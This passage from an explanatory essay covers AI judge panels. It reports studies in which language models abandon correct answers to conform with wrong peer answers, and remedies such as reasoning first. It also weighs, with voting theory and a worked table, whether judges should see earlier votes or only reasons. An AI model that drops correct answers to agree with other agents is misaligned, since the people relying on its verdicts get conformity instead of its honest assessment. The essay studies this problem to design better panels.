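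Devil's Advocate did little because the planted dissenter also gave a wrong answer. When one of four peers gave the right answer instead, models abandoned 15% of their own correct answers on MMLU, down from 23%. Adding a dissenter just to break up unanimity probably won't help much.

Reasoning first was the partial exception. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and formal logic, it clearly raised both resistance (from 71% to 78%) and receptivity (from 63% to 73%). On the other 37 subjects, which mostly test recall, neither changed clearly. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning first raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gains to correct derivations, which give a model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. They divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who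 knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

By this account, reasoning should help a judge that can apply the leap-year rule more than it helps one choosing between two poems. However, the models in this experiment were answering questions themselves, not judging answers. The researchers also tested reasoning only with unanimous peers and tried only one wording of each remedy.

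On these two measures, a blind judge has a resistance of 100% and a receptivity of zero. Zero receptivity is a disadvantage to the panel only when a judge would have learned something that the final count doesn't supply.

### When the votes are worth showing

*Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) proved that a team whose members have equal votes and draw on independent evidence does best when everyone ignores the earlier votes. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) found that visible votes can help if some members have better evidence than others, and that the voting order then matters. Hiding the tally may therefore hurt a panel that has a strong judge among weak ones.

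Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, four are right 60% of the time, and all five err independently.

| Procedure | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| Blind, equal votes | 79% |
| Tally on view, strong judge first, the others follow it | 90% |
| Tally on view, strong judge last, weak judges follow any lead of two | 74% |
| Blind, strong judge's vote outweighs the other four | 90% |

Showing the votes helps a lot if the strong judge goes first and hurts if it goes last. But putting the strong judge first requires knowing which judge is strong, and an operator who knows that can get the same 90% from a blind panel by giving that judge more weight. If the strong judge varies from item to item, the operator can ask each judge for a probability and weight the votes accordingly, provided the probabilities are reliable.

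Visible votes may also produce agreement sooner. In *POIROT*, agents cast identical votes in 0% to 39% of cases before they read each other's reports and in 30% to 79% afterwards. A panel with two options and an odd number of judges doesn't need agreement, though, because one side always has a majority. Agreement is more useful when a verdict must be unanimous, but Rhim and Goyal proved that under that rule, seeing earlier votes can't make an ideal team more accurate.

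The case for showing reasons is stronger. If four judges have overlooked the rule about century years, the fifth can point it out in one sentence, but they can't learn of it from blind votes, however those votes are weighted. In Xu and colleagues' groups, two weaker models read a stronger model's reasons over several rounds, and the groups were slightly more accurate than the stronger model alone. The benefit should be greatest when judges can check a reason and then vote again.

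After a blind first round, an operator could show each judge one argument for A and one for B, without saying how many judges supported either, and then have the judges vote again. This would leave out any closing line about unanimity. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, that kind of line more than doubled the number of right answers Llama-3.1-8B gave up. Showing one argument per side could also give a bad argument more prominence than it deserves, so the operator would need to compare the second vote with the first on items with known answers.
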